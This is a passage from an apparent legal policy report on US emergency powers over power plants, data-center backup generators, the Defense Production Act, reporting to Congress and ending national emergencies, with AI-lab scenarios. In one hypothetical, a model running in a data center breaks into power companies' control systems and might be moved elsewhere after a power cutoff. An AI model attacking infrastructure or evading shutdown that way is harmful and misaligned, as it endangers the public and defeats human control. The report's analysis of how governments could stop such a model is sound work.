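2. The two preceding subsections let utilities coordinate voluntarily, and let a state or utility ask for a federal order. Congress put section 202(c) after them, which suggests a last resort.
3. States have decided which power plants to build and close for almost a century, and the act preserves that role.

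The ruling has not closed the plant. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reports that the department issued another Campbell order in November and that the owner has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open. Seven 90-day orders total 630 days, a long time for a temporary power. A coalition led by West Virginia has asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*.

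### Backup generators in the January 2026 storm

On January 22, 2026, with Winter Storm Fern approaching, Wright wrote to grid operators asking them to be ready to use their customers' backup generators. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Orders to Deploy Backup Generation in the Mid-Atlantic* (2026) put the unused backup capacity nationwide at more than 35 gigawatts. Three grid operators then received orders:

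- **ERCOT**, which runs most of the Texas grid, expected demand to reach about 84,000 megawatts, above its winter record of 80,560, according to ERCOT's *Request for Emergency Order Under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act* (2026). Its order ran from January 24 to 27.
- **PJM**, which serves all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., expected about 147,000 megawatts. Its order ran from January 26 to 31.
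- **Duke Energy**, in the Carolinas, had an order from January 26 to 30.

Those megawatt figures are for total demand on each grid. The ERCOT and PJM orders did not set an amount for data centers to supply.

The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* let the grid operator ERCOT direct backup generators at data centers, including "hyperscaler facilities" (those of the largest cloud companies), and at other large industrial and commercial sites. ERCOT could do this only as a last resort, just before or during a level 3 energy emergency alert, the stage at which operators start cutting off customers. The order exempted generators serving hospitals, 911 call centers, defense sites and similar facilities. ERCOT had to tell the department within a day which generators it had used.

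The department amended the order the next day. The amended version let generators run even if they exceeded the limits in their federal environmental permits (ERCOT, 2026). Many backup generators burn diesel, and in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*, Wittenberg (2026) warned that the January orders could expose nearby communities to dangerous emissions.

The department has since used the same approach in warm weather, issuing PJM orders covering backup generators in May and July. The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) records that conditions on the evening of July 2 "nearly compelled" PJM to call on the generators. PJM had forecast a peak of about 162,860 megawatts that day. Combs's *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (2026) reports that another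 order, in October, let a power distributor direct large customers to backup power.

No court appears to have ruled on a generator order, though the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) shows that in February the department granted a request to rehear the ERCOT order. The generator orders would be easier to defend than the Campbell order. They lasted days, responded to severe weather, and followed requests from the grid operators, although in January the operators were answering Wright's letter. The D.C. Circuit described addressing blackouts caused by extreme weather as a traditional use of the power.

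A data center owner might object that it is a customer, not a utility, and that section 202(c) was meant for companies in the electricity business. It could point out that the Federal Power Act leaves the regulation of power plants to the states except where the Act specifically provides otherwise. The government would answer that the section lets the secretary require "generation" without limiting who must do the generating. That is a fair reading of the text, but no court has yet decided whether it applies to a customer's own equipment.

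### Section 215A and attacks on the grid

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in 2015. Its emergency powers apply only after the president identifies a "grid security emergency" in writing. This is a cyberattack, electromagnetic pulse, solar storm or physical attack that is causing, or is about to cause, serious harm to the reliability of critical parts of the grid.

The secretary of energy can then order whatever emergency measures are necessary to protect or restore those parts of the grid. The orders can apply to any owner, user or operator of critical electric infrastructure. Each order lasts at most 15 days, and the secretary can renew it only if the president confirms in writing that the emergency continues or that the measures are still needed. No use of this power is publicly known.

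### Could an order cut off a data center?

The January orders came close to taking data centers off the grid. In Bryson (2026), *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)*, PJM asked for authority to make data centers use their generators "instead of grid power." In response, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06* required only that the generators operate.

Under the order as written, a lab with a 500-megawatt cluster and 300 megawatts of backup could run its generators, draw the other 200 megawatts from the grid and keep training. Under PJM's wording, it might have to shut down two-fifths of its computing.

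Section 202(c) doesn't mention disconnecting anyone, but the government could argue that a power to direct "delivery" lets the secretary send electricity to homes and hospitals instead of a data center. The Congressional Research Service gave this view some support when it wrote that the section lets the department require "almost any change" to the electricity system on a temporary basis. The argument seems sound in a severe shortage, but the government might not need it, because reliability standards already require grid operators to plan for cutting off customers when supply runs out.

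The argument fails if electricity is plentiful and the president simply wants to stop a training run. The "other causes" in section 202(c) follow a list of shortages and surges in demand, so they are best read as other causes of a supply problem, and a model that might help someone make a biological weapon does not cause one. After the Campbell ruling, the department would also have trouble defending a shortage it had invented as a pretext.

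Section 215A is more promising for the government, because "emergency measures" could include disconnection. Suppose a model running in a Virginia data center is breaking into power companies' control systems. The president could declare a grid security emergency, and the secretary could order the local utility to cut the site's power. The order would directly protect the grid, which is the section's purpose. The order would be much harder to justify if the model were attacking banks.

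Even a lawful cutoff might not stop the computing. The site could switch to its own generators, and the secretary would then need to order the data center itself to shut down. The section's reference to any "user" of critical electric infrastructure might cover a large data center connected directly to the transmission system, but the secretary's power over the data center is less certain than the power over the utility. The model's operator might also move it to a data center in another state or abroad.

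### The national energy emergency

President Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025, finding that the country's "insufficient energy production, transportation, refining, and generation" posed an unusual and extraordinary threat. The following month, the Senate voted down an attempt to end the emergency.

Wright's authority over power plants and generators does not depend on the declaration, but his orders cite it as evidence that the danger is serious. They also quote a separate April 2025 executive order that attributes the surge in electricity demand partly to AI data centers.

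The declaration has had a more direct effect on environmental reviews. In April 2025 the Interior Department relied on it to shorten some reviews of energy projects to as little as 14 days.

### Paying for new supply under DPA Title III

Financial aid under Title III is useful for building things that a priority order cannot produce, such as a transmission line, because the company gets money and not just an obligation.

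Before using purchases or subsidies under section 303, the president must personally determine in writing that:

- the item is essential to the national defense;
- American industry cannot reasonably be expected to supply it in time without government action; and
- this kind of support is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need.

During a declared national emergency, such as the one over energy, the president can waive the section 303 determination and the usual requirement for an act of Congress when support for one shortfall exceeds $50 million. H.R. 7688 would loosen some of these controls while tightening the priority power. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would move the determination from the president to a member of an interagency committee, drop the requirement for an act of Congress, and raise the amount the DPA Fund can carry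 over each year from $750 million to $2 billion.

In April 2026, Trump issued a series of determinations on energy. One covers natural gas, including its transmission, processing and storage. Another covers "grid infrastructure," including transformers, transmission lines and conductors. The reasons Roll Call quotes from the gas determination are American defense operations and the energy security of allies, not data centers. But data centers also need transformers and transmission lines, so the determinations could support projects that serve AI companies.

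The money comes from $1 billion that Congress provided in July 2025, which remains available until September 30, 2027. Roll Call lists these commitments as of October 2026:

| Project | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants | Up to $425 million |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | Up to $75 million |
| Transmission for Appalachian Power customers in Virginia and West Virginia | Up to $50 million |
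| Constitution Pipeline, carrying gas from Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |

These add up to as much as $592 million, well over half the fund. Vice President JD Vance also announced support for a Texas oil refinery without giving an amount. If the coal plants all count as one shortfall, their upgrades total more than eight times the $50 million limit and would need a waiver or authorization from Congress.

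The transmission project is the most clearly useful to data centers. It should add about 290 megawatts of capacity, which could supply one large site, though the line will also serve the utility's other customers. An export terminal does not increase the US electricity supply.

Trump has also changed who can use the DPA for energy. In March 2026 he authorized Wright to offer financial incentives, and in September he gave similar authority to Interior Secretary Doug Burgum. The local news site Fingerlakes1.com explains in *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026) that each secretary can now act alone on the forms of energy their department is responsible for. The order also lets the secretaries of interior, commerce and energy independently use delegated powers under section 101, which covers priority and allocation orders. Disputes between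 Interior and Energy go first to the National Energy Dominance Council, and also to the National Security Council if they affect military operations or defense infrastructure. A company seeking federal help with a power project may therefore have two departments to approach, but they could give it conflicting instructions.

### Emergency or long-term policy?

Critics say the administration is using emergency law to choose the country's power plants. The Michigan attorney general's office argued that the department had never before delayed a plant's retirement without a request from its utility or a local government body, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration leans on coal power plants to address rising energy demand*. Benjamin Chagnon, who argued the case for the environmental groups, told Inside Climate News that a driver who sees a red light ahead should use the regular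 brake, not the emergency brake. The outlet counted 13 orders that Wright had issued in a year to keep plants open.

The administration argues that demand is rising faster than supply and that waiting for a blackout would lead to deaths. Good evidence supports the first claim. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, found that PJM faces a high risk of shortfalls over the next five years and that data centers are the main cause of its growing demand. The department also argued in court that the Federal Power Act gives Wright broad authority to prevent plants from closing (Goldberg, 2026, *Coal Plant Order Was Right Call, Energy Dept. Tells DC Circ*).

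Howland (2026), in *DOE emergency orders are incurring additional costs. What are the benefits?*, found that some of the plants kept open by the orders ran when the grid was under strain and may have made it more reliable. The Sierra Club, which opposes the orders, estimates that keeping all the plants running costs about $550 million a year.

But states and utilities can plan for a risk spread over five years, which weakens the case for an emergency order. If forecasts of data center growth were enough to justify one, an energy secretary could find an emergency in almost any state, as the Florida order suggests. The D.C. Circuit warned that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). If the full court leaves the ruling in place, the department could still turn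 on data centers' generators in a storm, but it would need help from the states or Congress to keep old plants open for years to supply AI companies.

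## What the president must report to Congress

The Department of Energy publishes its emergency orders on power plants and backup generators, but section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act does not require the department to report them to Congress. Other emergency laws require reports that the public may never see, and a few bar the president from acting until Congress has received notice or voted.

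A president who only has to report an action to Congress can take it whether or not anyone there reads the report. If the law requires approval, the action cannot go ahead without a vote. If it requires publication, anyone can read the order, including the company's customers and competitors.

Purchases above $50 million under Title III of the Defense Production Act normally need an act of Congress. A president who has declared an emergency can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block a foreign company from renting accelerators, and needs only to report this to Congress. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic did not have to be approved or published.

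### The duties, power by power

| Power | What Congress must receive | Who receives it | When | If it does not arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEA: declaration | The declaration | Congress, and the public through the Federal Register | Immediately | No stated consequence |
| NEA: choice of powers | The names of the statutes the president will use | The same | Before using them | The president may not use those powers |
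| NEA: renewal | A notice that the emergency continues | The same | In the 90 days before each anniversary | The emergency ends |
| NEA: orders and rules | Significant presidential orders, and agencies' rules | Congress, in confidence where appropriate | Promptly | No stated consequence |
| NEA: spending | Total spending directly attributable to the emergency powers | Congress | Within 90 days after each six-month period, and within 90 days after the emergency ends | No stated consequence |
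| IEEPA | Consultation, a report with reasons, and updates | Congress | Consultation beforehand "in every possible instance"; the report immediately; updates at least every six months | No stated consequence |
| DPA Title I | A committee report on planning for priority and allocation orders | Senate Banking and House Financial Services committees | By March 31 each year | No stated consequence |
| DPA Title III | Written notice of a shortfall; above $50 million, a 30-day wait and, for purchases and subsidies, an act of Congress | The same two committees | Before acting | The president may not act, unless a waiver applies |
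| Selective Service Act, section 18 | Notice of an order above $25 million | Armed services committees | 60 days before the order | The president may not place the order |
| Export controls | A report on the controls as a whole | Congress | Yearly | No stated consequence |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Nothing | – | – | – |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | Notice of a grid security emergency, with reasons | The relevant committees | Promptly | No stated consequence |
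| Section 706 | Nothing in advance; a request for money if the government owes compensation | Congress | Afterward | No stated consequence |

None of these laws cancels an action because the president failed to report on it afterward. Missing a requirement has a real consequence only if the president had to meet it before acting or before continuing an emergency for another year.

Throughout an emergency, the NEA (50 U.S.C. 1641) requires the president to keep a file and index of significant orders, and each agency to do the same for its rules. These orders and rules can go to Congress in confidence, so a classified order might never appear in the Federal Register, as long as an earlier published order had named the statute it relies on.

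The same duties apply after Congress declares war, so they would cover some uses of Section 706, which has no reporting requirement of its own. But a president who took over fiber links after proclaiming only a threat of war apparently would not have to report to Congress under either law. Public Law 85-804 leaves a similar gap because it is exempt from all of the NEA's procedures. The government could promise to cover a lab's losses from a risky defense project without listing the promise in the NEA's spending reports.

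IEEPA requires the most informative report. The U.S. Code tells the president to explain:

- the circumstances that make the action necessary;
- why they amount to an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad;
- which powers the president will use, and how;
- why those actions are necessary; and
- which foreign countries they target, and why.

The duty to consult Congress before acting is much looser than the duty to report. A president could say that consultation was impossible because the target would have moved its money or model weights in the meantime.

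These deadlines are slow by the standards of AI. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models, for example, lasted 18 days. Suppose a president declares an emergency on January 10 and blocks a foreign company from renting American accelerators that day. Congress should get the reasons immediately and an update by about July 10, but the first spending report would not be due until October 8.

### Missing reports on spending

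The clearest evidence on compliance concerns the NEA's spending reports. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act Expenditure Reports* (2023) searched the database in which the House and Senate record documents they receive. It found evidence of reports on emergencies that invoked IEEPA, but no recorded report on any emergency that relied only on other laws. It cautioned that the database would not show reports that agencies may have sent directly to committees.

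A likely reason is that presidents authorize the treasury secretary to submit the spending reports when they declare an emergency under IEEPA, but don't assign that job to anyone in their other emergency declarations.

President Trump declared the COVID-19 emergency on March 13, 2020, and it ended on April 10, 2023, according to the U.S. Code. The emergency spanned six full six-month periods, so the NEA required six regular reports and a final one. Some members of Congress asked for the reports, which were apparently unavailable. On July 7, 2023, President Biden authorized the health secretary to submit them. By then the deadlines for all six regular reports had passed, and the final report was due two days later.

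The COVID-19 emergency let the government waive limits on Defense Production Act loans. A president who declared an emergency to pay for chip plants or electrical transformers for AI would have to send Congress the same kind of spending reports that the COVID-19 emergency required.

Even a report that arrives on time can be hard to find. The clerks' offices record it, pass it to a committee and keep no copy, and the Congressional Research Service found no single repository for reports to Congress. A recent law requires the Government Publishing Office to put agencies' reports to Congress online, but it doesn't cover reports from the president.

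The spending reports would also reveal little about most AI orders. The NEA does not define "directly attributable," and it requires the president to report only what the government spent. If a president barred a cloud company from serving a customer worth $40 million a year, the report might include only a few officials' salaries, not the company's lost revenue.

### What Congress learns about the DPA

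Congress's joint committee on defense production stopped operating in 1977, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The main regular report on Title I now comes from the Defense Production Act Committee, a group of agency heads within the executive branch.

When Congress created the Defense Production Act Committee in 2009, it required a yearly report on all uses of the act and told the president to appoint an executive director. No president appointed one, and in 2014 Congress dropped the requirement for a director and narrowed the report to Title I of the act, the Congressional Research Service found.

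The report doesn't have to list any orders. The U.S. Code requires agencies' contingency plans, recommendations, copies of the rules, and a signed statement from each member agreeing with the report. Even if the Commerce Department allocated half the country's cloud capacity in a given year, the committee could meet these requirements without mentioning it. The duty to report is also temporary. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the draft stopgap act, moved the DPA's expiry date to December 11, 2026. If the DPA lapses and Congress does not revive it, no report will be due in March 2027.

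The rules for Title III are much stricter, since the president must notify Congress before acting and give reasons. But the U.S. Code lets the president waive the notice, the 30-day wait and the need for an act of Congress for emergencies and severe shortfalls. The Congressional Research Service found that presidents have used this waiver "with some regularity." Trump used it in each of his April 2026 determinations on energy. Congress has also suspended some of these requirements itself. In March 2020 it lifted the 30-day wait for one year and the need for an act of Congress for two.

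### A threat made by telephone

Suppose a Defense Department official calls the chief executive of a frontier lab and asks for private access to an unreleased model with its safeguards removed. The official says the request is classified and the president will use the Defense Production Act if the lab refuses. The lab agrees.

None of the laws in the table would require anyone to tell Congress. The NEA covers declarations, orders, rules and spending, and a telephone call is none of these. The president has not used IEEPA, and the DPA's yearly report does not have to mention orders, let alone threats. More formal versions of the demand would trigger some duties, but fewer than one might expect:

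| How the government makes the demand | What Congress must receive |
|---|---|
| A telephone call and a threat | Nothing |
| A classified rated order under the DPA | Nothing about that order |
| A DPA purchase to fix a shortfall | Advance notice, unless the president waives it |
| An export-control letter | Nothing about that letter until the yearly report, if then |
| An IEEPA order concerning a foreign investor in the lab | An immediate report with reasons, possibly in confidence |

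Congress might still find out in other ways. A separate law requires the president to keep the intelligence committees informed about intelligence activities, and those could include a demand from the National Security Agency. If the department paid the lab, it would have to use money Congress had appropriated, though a classified budget line might not reveal the threat behind the contract.

Defense Secretary Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic in February 2026 was this kind of threat, except that the company refused publicly. If Anthropic had quietly accepted, these laws would not have required the department to disclose how it got the agreement.

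H.R. 7688, the pending House bill on the DPA, would fill some of the gaps. Each agency with DPA powers would have to produce a yearly strategy for Congress, including a comprehensive list of its actions under Titles I and III. The bill would also create a dashboard of all DPA actions and require officials to testify after each yearly report. Each agency's list would have to include classified rated orders, but probably not the telephone call, because an official who only threatens to use the DPA has arguably taken no action under it.

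The list could also be too long to be useful. At its pre-pandemic rate, the Defense Department alone would add more than 800 rated orders a day. An order forcing a lab to hand over a model could be one line among thousands of routine purchases. Congress could avoid this by requiring a separate notice whenever an agency overrides a company's refusal or uses an allocation order.

### Do reports restrain a president?

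The main argument against relying on reports is that a president loses nothing by failing to send one. An IEEPA order stays in force even if the president never sends the six-month update, and courts are unlikely to enforce the reporting requirement. In *Guerrero v. Clinton* (1998), the Ninth Circuit declined to review whether a report to Congress was adequate, reasoning that Congress was better placed to judge. A court would probably treat a lab's complaint about a missing report the same way.

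Congress can write a reporting duty that a president cannot safely ignore. Under the NEA, for example, an emergency ends unless the president sends Congress a renewal notice each year. But the threat of losing the emergency does not guarantee that the notice will be thoughtful. Casey and colleagues report that some experts consider the renewals "pro forma," meaning that presidents complete them without much reconsideration.

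Other people can use what the president reports. Suppose a president stopped a training run by citing a Japanese bank's loan to the lab, but the IEEPA report focused on what the model could do. The lab could quote the report in court as evidence that the loan was a pretext, much as the government's own documents counted against it in the TikTok case.

A reporting duty can also help Congress when reports are missing, because members can demand a specific document that the law requires. Some did so over COVID-19 spending, and a House subcommittee examined the NEA's oversight rules at a hearing on May 24, 2023 (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, *Never-Ending Emergencies*, 2023). Biden's memorandum came six weeks later, so the pressure may have worked, though only after the emergency was over.

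The reply is convincing for IEEPA, which requires the president to give reasons at the start. It is much weaker for the NEA's spending reports, which contain no reasons, and for the DPA's yearly report, which can omit every order. Journalists benefit least, because the law often allows a report to go to Congress without being published.

Several proposals would make reports easier to use. POGO wants presidents to explain each declaration and renewal, estimate how long the emergency will last, and publish their reports, including those on spending. A bill from Senator Roger Marshall and Representative Paul Gosar would let the public search future spending reports online, according to the Cato Institute's *Enhancing Transparency over Emergency Spending Reporting*. The Congressional Research Service has suggested having the agencies that use the powers submit the reports, and requiring an explanation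 when a report records no spending.

H.R. 7688 would add a penalty by holding back money from the DPA Fund if an agency repeatedly failed to submit complete reports. But the president's own budget director would be in charge of this, and an agency doesn't need the fund to place a priority or allocation order. The Commerce Department could therefore keep allocating accelerators while its reports were overdue.

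An amendment on the House Rules Committee (2026) website, dated June 2026, would limit government control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market to one year. The president could extend that by up to 180 days without Congress's approval, but only by personally reporting to Congress that the extension was essential to national defense. If the government were rationing memory chips, for example, the controls would end after a year unless the president sent the report.

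## How Congress can end these powers, and whether it ever has

Congress may be unable to end an emergency even if it receives full reports on it. If the president vetoes a resolution to end a national emergency, overriding the veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, and Congress has never done that. It appears to have ended only one emergency under the National Emergencies Act, in April 2023, with a measure that President Biden signed.

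### From a simple majority to two-thirds

Congress meant it to be much easier to end an emergency than it is now. The 1976 act let Congress do so by concurrent resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each chamber and no presidential signature. Lawyers call this a legislative veto, and Congress had put versions of it in many other laws.

The Supreme Court rejected the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and the attorney general had suspended his deportation. The law let either chamber of Congress cancel such a suspension, and the House did so in December 1975. The Court ruled 7–2 that this was unconstitutional. The House's vote changed the legal rights of someone outside Congress, so it was a legislative act, and the Constitution requires both chambers to pass such acts and present them to the president. A concurrent resolution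 under the NEA would have passed both chambers but would not have gone to the president. Two weeks later, the Court affirmed a ruling against a legislative veto that also required both chambers to vote.

In 1985 Congress amended the NEA to require a joint resolution to end an emergency, which the president can veto. The sponsor, Senator Charles Mathias, had helped lead the committee behind the original act. According to the Congressional Research Service, he argued that the Court's decision required the change and that it would make little practical difference. If most of Congress wanted to end an emergency and the president disagreed, he said, they would be at the "same point of impasse" under either procedure.

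Under the law Congress passed in 1976, a majority of each chamber could end an emergency by concurrent resolution. With everyone voting, that meant 218 representatives and 51 senators. After *Chadha*, a president could have ignored such a resolution. Congress now needs 290 representatives and 67 senators to end an emergency over a president's veto, so a president can keep one going with the support of 34 senators.

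A resolution without legal force can achieve little, as a vote on the war with Iran shows. In June 2026, both chambers adopted a resolution, by 50–48 in the Senate, directing President Trump to remove US forces from hostilities against Iran. ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026) reported that the measure lacked the force of law and that a White House official said it had "no significance."

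### The fast track, day by day

Any member of Congress can introduce a joint resolution to end an emergency, and the NEA sets deadlines to prevent opponents from stalling it. Suppose a president declares an emergency over foreign misuse of AI on March 1, 2027, and uses IEEPA to bar a frontier lab from serving customers abroad. A House member introduces a termination resolution the same day.

The table applies the time limits in 50 U.S.C. 1622 and assumes that each step takes the full time allowed. It also assumes that Congress moves the resolution between stages on the same day, and that the override votes, which have no deadline, take a week.

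| Step | Time allowed | If both chambers pass the same text | If they need a conference committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration, and referral to a House committee | – | March 1 | March 1 |
| House committee reports | 15 days | March 16 | March 16 |
| House votes | 3 days | March 19 | March 19 |
| Senate committee reports | 15 days | April 3 | April 3 |
| Senate votes | 3 days | April 6 | April 6 |
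| Conference committee reports | 6 days | – | April 12 |
| Both chambers vote on the agreed text | 6 days | – | April 18 |
| President signs or vetoes | 10 days, not counting Sundays | April 17 | April 29 |
| Both chambers vote to override | No limit | April 24 | May 6 |

The emergency would therefore last 54 days, or 66 with a conference, even if two-thirds of both chambers opposed it from the start.

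Congress can move faster than this. In 2019, an attempt to override Trump's veto failed 39 days after he declared a border emergency. The Congressional Research Service found that neither chamber has ever relied fully on the statutory procedure. The House usually passes a special rule for each resolution, and senators usually agree on a timetable by unanimous consent.

Congress can also move much more slowly, because the NEA does little to enforce its deadlines. If a House committee misses the 15-day limit, a member can ask the full House to take the resolution from the committee, but a majority can set that request aside. Senate committees, by contrast, automatically lose control of a resolution after 15 days. A simple majority of the Senate can then pass it, without the 60 votes that most contested bills need to end debate. But senators might still need 60 votes to send the resolution to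 a conference or to reach a vote on overriding a veto.

Opponents can also use amendments to slow a resolution. If one chamber amends the other's text and they try to settle the difference without a conference, no deadline applies. An unrelated amendment could take a resolution off the fast track. In 2019, the House added a passage about anti-Semitism to a resolution on the war in Yemen. The resolution was moving under nearly identical procedures, and the Senate's parliamentarian reportedly decided that it no longer qualified for them.

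The Senate appears to allow only one fast-track vote on each emergency in every six-month period, counting from the date of the declaration, so a failed vote can prevent another for months. When a House resolution to end the COVID-19 emergency arrived on February 2, 2023, the Senate had already voted on that emergency in November, so the 15-day committee clock apparently did not start until a new period began on March 13. In the AI example, if the Senate rejected a resolution in April, its supporters would have to wait until September 1 to use the fast track again.

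### What the lab faces in the meantime

The NEA does not suspend emergency powers while Congress deliberates, so the order against the lab would remain in force throughout. If the lab earned $10 million a day from foreign customers, it would lose $540 million in 54 days. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted 18 days, the same length as the NEA's deadline for the first chamber to vote.

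The president could increase the pressure during those weeks. IEEPA would let officials demand sworn reports about the lab's foreign customers and freeze its foreign investors' shares. The president could also name additional statutes in later orders. A lab losing that much money might give the government early access to its next model in return for a license to serve its customers. If Congress then ended the emergency, the government would already have had that access.

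A court could help sooner, as when one granted Anthropic an injunction 17 days after the company sued. But a termination resolution might help the lab even before it passed, because the prospect of a public vote could make the president more willing to compromise.

### The six-month review that Congress stopped doing

Under the NEA, each chamber "shall meet to consider a vote" on every emergency within six months of its declaration and every six months after that. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House in 1975 that Congress was "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips periodically" with emergencies.

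The Senate Foreign Relations Committee met twice in 1980 to consider ending the emergency over Iran. Each time, it told the president in a letter that ending the emergency was not warranted. Its chair was Frank Church, who had led the inquiry that produced the National Emergencies Act. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another such meeting before a member introduced a termination resolution in 2005.

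Congress now treats the review as an opportunity to vote rather than a duty, and courts have not forced it to do more. In *Beacon Products v. Reagan* (1987), opponents of the Nicaragua embargo argued that the emergency had lapsed because Congress had not held its review. The First Circuit Court of Appeals disagreed, reasoning that the review provision gives members who want to end an emergency a chance to force a vote.

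The workload helps explain the neglect. With about 48 emergencies in force, each chamber would have to consider about 96 votes a year. Most of those emergencies support sanctions that few members want to lift, so Congress could group them and consider the disputed ones separately, but it has not set up a regular way to do so.

### The record

By February 2025, the Congressional Research Service had counted 16 termination resolutions, and 13 of them had received some attention on the House or Senate floor. The table summarizes those 13 and adds the main votes on Trump's energy and tariff emergencies, up to the House vote of February 2026. The first number in each pair is the count of votes to end the emergency.

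| Date | Emergency | House | Senate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2005 | Wage rules after Hurricane Katrina | No vote on ending it | – | President George W. Bush revoked his proclamation |
| February–March 2019 | Southern border | 245–182; override 248–181 | 59–41 | Trump vetoed it; the override failed |
| September–October 2019 | Southern border | 236–174 | 54–41; override 53–36 | Trump vetoed it; the override failed |
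| May–June 2021 | COVID-19 (two resolutions) | No vote on ending it | – | The House switched off the fast track |
| March 2022 | COVID-19 | No vote | 48–47 | Not enacted |
| November 2022 | COVID-19 | No vote | 62–36 | Not enacted |
| February–March 2023 | COVID-19 | 229–197 | 68–23 | Biden signed it on April 10 (Public Law 118-3) |
| July 2023 | Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria sanctions | Five defeats, with 26 to 30 votes in favor | – | Not enacted |
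| February 2025 | Energy | – | 47–52 | Not enacted |
| April 2, 2025 | Drugs from Canada, the basis for tariffs | No vote | 51–48 | Not enacted |
| April 30, 2025 | Trade deficits, the basis for worldwide tariffs | – | 49–49 | Not enacted |
| October 28, 2025 | Brazil, the basis for tariffs | No vote | 52–48 | Not enacted |
| October 29, 2025 | Drugs from Canada | No vote | 50–46 | Not enacted |
| October 30, 2025 | Trade deficits | No vote | 51–47 | Not enacted |
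| February 11, 2026 | Drugs from Canada | 219–211 | – | Not enacted |

The 2023 law appears to be the only termination resolution to have become law as of early December 2026. It is weak evidence that Congress can restrain a president. The Biden administration had already announced that it would end the COVID-19 emergency on May 11, 2023, and the law ended it 31 days earlier. The White House opposed the resolution at first, but Biden signed it.

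The 2005 case may be better evidence of the procedure's value. Bush had suspended a law requiring contractors on federal construction projects to pay locally prevailing wages. Representative George Miller introduced a resolution to end the emergency, and Bush revoked his proclamation 14 days later, just before Miller could have asked the House to take the resolution from its committee. Some Republicans had also objected to the suspension, so the approaching deadline may not have been why Bush revoked it.

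When presidents have resisted, Congress has fallen well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. In March 2019 the House needed 286 votes to override Trump's veto and got 248. In October the Senate needed 60 of the 89 votes cast and got 53. The strongest vote against a tariff emergency, 52–48 in the Senate on Brazil, was 15 votes short of what an override would have required.

The five votes in July 2023 suggest that many old emergencies continue because Congress supports them. More than 380 representatives voted to keep each of the five emergencies. A president who issued an AI order under a popular sanctions emergency would make the order harder to undo, because members who disliked only the order would have to vote on the whole emergency.

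### How the House stopped the clock

The House did not vote on the Senate resolutions against Trump's tariffs because its Republican majority had changed how the House counts days. On March 11, 2025, it adopted a rule that no day in the rest of that year's session would count as a "calendar day" for resolutions on the emergencies declared on February 1, the basis for the first tariffs on Canada. Supporters could ask for a vote only after a resolution had spent 15 calendar days in committee, and the rule kept them from reaching that point.

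The House did the same in April for resolutions on the worldwide tariffs, and in September it extended the pause on tariff resolutions through January 31, 2026. On February 10, Republican leaders tried to extend it again, until the end of July, but lost 214 to 217. The next day, the House voted to end the Canada emergency. Nine days later, the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

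Stopping the clock is probably legal. The Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules, and the NEA expressly recognizes that either chamber can change its fast-track procedure at any time. Democrats had used a similar method in 2021. They first switched off the fast track for Representative Paul Gosar's resolution on the COVID-19 emergency. Two days later Gosar introduced an identical resolution with a new number, so the House adopted a second rule that covered any resolution on that emergency.

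A majority that supports the president can therefore avoid a vote on an emergency that some of its own members oppose. But when the majority is narrow, a few members who want a vote can block the rule, as happened in February 2026.

Democrats are about to take control of the House. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) describes their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, as the presumptive speaker from January 3, 2027. A Democratic majority would have little reason to stop the count of days that forces a vote for Trump's benefit, so a resolution against an AI emergency would be more likely to reach the floor. It would still need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to survive a veto.

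### What termination leaves standing

Once an emergency ends, the president can no longer use the powers that depended on it. But under the NEA, ending the emergency does not affect actions already taken, unfinished proceedings, proceedings over earlier conduct, or rights, duties and penalties that already existed.

Suppose Congress ends the AI emergency on April 24. The lab can serve its foreign customers again. But if it secretly served one on March 20, the government can still penalize it, and has ten years to bring a case under IEEPA. Officials can also keep any information they obtained during the emergency. Any data center the Defense Department had built under its emergency construction power would remain.

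IEEPA also lets a president keep property blocked after an emergency ends if claims involving the foreign country make this necessary, unless Congress forbids it when ending the emergency. This exception could matter if the government had frozen a foreign state's stake in an AI lab and American companies had claims against that state.

The NEA does not expressly bar a president from declaring the same emergency again the next day. The lab could argue that the new declaration defied a law Congress had just passed over a veto, which would put the president in the weakest of Justice Jackson's three categories. The government would reply that Congress had ended one emergency but left the power to declare others intact. The NEA's text favors the government, though a court might be less deferential if the circumstances had not changed since Congress ended the first emergency.

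A president might not need a new declaration, because the same order might fit under the 2015 emergency on malicious cyber activity. A careful sponsor would have to consider ending that emergency too. Export controls, the energy secretary's emergency orders and priority orders under the DPA don't depend on the NEA. If the president had stopped the lab's foreign sales through a Commerce Department letter, as in June 2026, Congress would have no national emergency to end.

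Tariffs are an example of a president switching from one statute to another. *Why the Senate won't vote to repeal new Canada tariffs* (Everett, 2026) reported in September that Trump had based new tariffs on Canada on a nearly century-old law, which does not let individual senators force a floor vote as they could under the NEA.

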